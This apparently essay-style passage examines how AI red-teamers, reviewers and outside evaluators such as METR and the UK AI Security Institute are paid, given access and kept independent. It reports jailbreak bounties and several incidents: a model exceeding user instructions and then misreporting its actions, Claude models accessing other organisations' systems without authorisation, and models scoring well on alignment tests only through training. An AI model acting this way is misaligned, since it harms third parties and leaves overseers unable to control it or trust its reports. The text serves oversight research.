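OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5 had a similar structure. The company offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden biology questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers by several methods. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. A tester who found a different danger would not have earned either prize for it.

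Bounties also attract less effort as a model gets safer. Suppose 40 hours of work has an 80% chance of finding a fault in a poorly protected model and a 5% chance in a well-protected one. A $25,000 bounty would then pay an average of $20,000 for testing the first model and $1,250 for testing the second, while a wage of $50 an hour would pay $2,000 for either. Paying reviewers for each error they catch has the same problem when the AI is rarely wrong.

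An unclaimed bounty could mean that the model is safe or that nobody tried very hard, so the organiser needs to record how much effort people made. Before the public contest, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier version of Anthropic's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. If finding one took such people 1,000 hours on average, they would have had only about a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. This is decent evidence that the filters were hard to break for people with those skills and methods.

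Under hourly pay, a contractor who tries 40 variations of a failed prompt earns as much as one who spends the same time devising a new attack. Developers rarely publish what they pay for such work, but Varsha Bansal reported in the *Guardian* in September 2025 that people rating answers from Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, or $21 if they had specialist knowledge. One rater said the time allowed for a task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, during which raters had to read and fact-check about 500 words. Such a short time limit makes hourly pay reward speed almost as strongly as pay per item does.

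An employer can combine the two kinds of pay. A $2,000 fee for 40 hours of logged attempts, plus a $5,000 bounty, would pay the tester an average of $6,000 for the weak model and $2,250 for the strong one. The tester would still have a reason to look for faults, and the employer would get a record of the attempts that failed. Someone would have to read some of the logs, since a tester could pad them with near-identical attempts.

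### How METR pays people to be timed

METR pays people to complete tasks and uses their times to measure the ability of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model can complete at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure using 170 tasks and human times from skilled people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task with little background on it, as a new employee or freelancer would.

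On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that supplied some of those times, METR paid experts an average of about $1,855 for each eight-hour attempt, or roughly $230 an hour. METR has also paid bonuses for speed, because it wanted to time successful attempts, not measure how often people succeed. Contractors commonly gave up when they realised a task would take too long, and moved on to tasks where they might still earn a bonus. If slower people tend to drop out, the remaining times will make hard tasks look quicker for humans than they are. The dropouts also make people look less capable of long tasks.

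The second problem can greatly affect comparisons between people and AI. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, from the point where its success rate crosses that of humans. The result was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. It fell to 35.9 minutes under the assumption that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The larger number was not meant literally and was used to argue for better human data. An employer that compares its reviewers with an AI monitor should check that the reviewers had a reason to finish the difficult items.

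### When testers' findings stopped or slowed a release

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026: *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

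Internal testers can work on a model for weeks before anyone outside sees it, and they can take their findings straight to the people who decide. They also depend on those people for their jobs. Salaried testing can still work. In one case, a company cancelled the planned release of a major product because of what its own staff had found.

A finding can also change the conditions of a release without stopping it. After internal tests in August, OpenAI could not rule out that another model, Astra, had a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the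 critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful use.

These cases can't show how often testers change a company's decision, because outsiders seldom hear about warnings that were overruled. A developer could help by publishing, for each release, how many serious objections its testers raised and how many of those its managers overruled.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, though not for their salaries. In October 2025, Anthropic published its first trial risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. The terms of METR's later work for Anthropic varied a good deal, as three examples from autumn 2026 show.

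| Published | What METR examined | What it had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests of its own | Could review and edit it |
| October | The misalignment section of the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact it or veto publication |
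| November | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information |

METR published the October review under the heaviest restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

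The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator who saw only the public version would probably have been too reassuring.

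METR had already been critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research (METR, 2026). It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before the company responded, much as a review tool can store a reviewer's first judgement.

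In October Anthropic offered METR better terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It gave up its veto over their conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but can still require them to redact certain sensitive material.

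METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors progress faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. But they can't check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

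On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time. Even with so much access, METR could still disagree with the company in public.

Giving evaluators access can also help before they have read anything. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth incident. The company then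 scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This suggests that access matters, though one failed team is weak evidence. Developers could use the same method to test evaluators, just as employers plant errors to test reviewers.

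### How independent METR is

METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free model access from them. It gets most of its money from donors and a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A forum post by Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, describes a looser rule that allowed donations from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of METR's funding.

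Barnes also acknowledges that free model access creates a conflicting incentive, and that the salaries AI companies offer make it harder for METR to recruit. Those salaries could also affect independence, because an evaluator who might later want a job at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. An evaluation contract could include a waiting period before either side hires from the other, but that might be hard to accept in a field with few experts.

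In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't make a government regulator leave.

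METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that its ties to the company don't make it useless. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic still chooses which evaluators to admit, even though METR doesn't take its money. Factory auditors in Gujarat became much more honest under a reform in which factories neither chose nor paid them. METR depends less on any one company when several take part, as in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

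Even a fully independent evaluator needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A company's alignment scores may improve only because training has taught the model to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on private judgements. This is a strong argument for publishing more evidence, but evaluators can still catch plain mistakes, such as the miscounted survey answer.

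### Government testers and compulsory audits

The UK AI Security Institute is the most clearly independent financially, since the British government pays its staff. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff £65,000 to £145,000 a year. However, the institute isn't a regulator, and developers give it early access to models voluntarily.

The institute has published findings that embarrassed both a developer and itself. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice but no longer is. If testers' pay or contracts had depended on a clean record, they would have had a reason to keep quiet about their own part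 in the incident.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to adopt a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A legal duty prevents a developer from ending outside review when it becomes inconvenient. As in Gujarat, the honesty of the audits may depend on who selects the auditors and whether anyone repeats some of their tests.

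### Time pressure and strain

Evaluators often have to work quickly because they get access shortly before a release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 for its own tests, which only supplemented the information Anthropic provided. It had tested the earlier Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) reported that these tasks were not enough to set that limit and that it would have to develop harder ones.

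This makes the period before a release a bad time to invent tests. A developer can help by paying for new tasks between releases, or by giving evaluators continuous access so they don't start from nothing each time. An evaluator can protect itself by agreeing in advance which tests it must finish, and by publishing a list of those it had to drop. Otherwise readers may mistake a short report with no alarming findings for a thorough one.

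Red teaming can also be distressing. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse and colleagues argue that it differs from ordinary content moderation, which involves reading abuse that someone else wrote, because testers have to take part. They may spend the day playing an abuser or a terrorist to see whether the model complies. The paper compares this with the work of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and suggests adapting the ways those professions protect themselves, such as the routines actors use to leave a role behind after a performance.

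Pendse and colleagues argue mainly by analogy, so an employer can't learn from their paper how many testers become ill or which measures work best. Other evidence is mostly anecdotal. One of the Gemini raters in Bansal's article described anxiety and panic attacks caused by the pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day. Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends letting testers disengage when they need to and giving them mental health support.

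How testers are paid affects whether they can afford to take breaks from disturbing material. A salaried employee who takes an afternoon off from violent content loses no money, while an hourly contractor loses half a day's pay and a bounty hunter may lose the prize to a rival. An employer who wants contractors to take such breaks should pay for them. It could also rotate people between disturbing and ordinary material, which would give them some relief and keep the team's coverage of the worst subjects from depending on one person's resilience.

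### What companies do not publish

The large AI companies don't publish what they pay contract reviewers and raters across their projects, how long those people stay, or what share of known errors they catch. The available pay figures come from journalists, job advertisements and prize announcements. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is one of the few with a published detection rate, but the people tested were not the company's regular reviewers.

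Without turnover figures, it is hard to know whether the problems of long-term review affect these workers. Boredom and growing trust in the AI would matter more if most of the roughly 50,000 contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms worked steadily for months. Inexperience would matter more if a few thousand people did most of the work while the rest left within weeks.

Before signing a contract for review or testing, a buyer can usefully ask what hourly rate the workers receive, how much time they get per item, and how long a typical worker has been on the project. The buyer can also ask for the detection and false-alarm rates from tests with planted errors, and how many errors were planted. A contractor that can't supply these test results probably doesn't know how well its reviewers perform.
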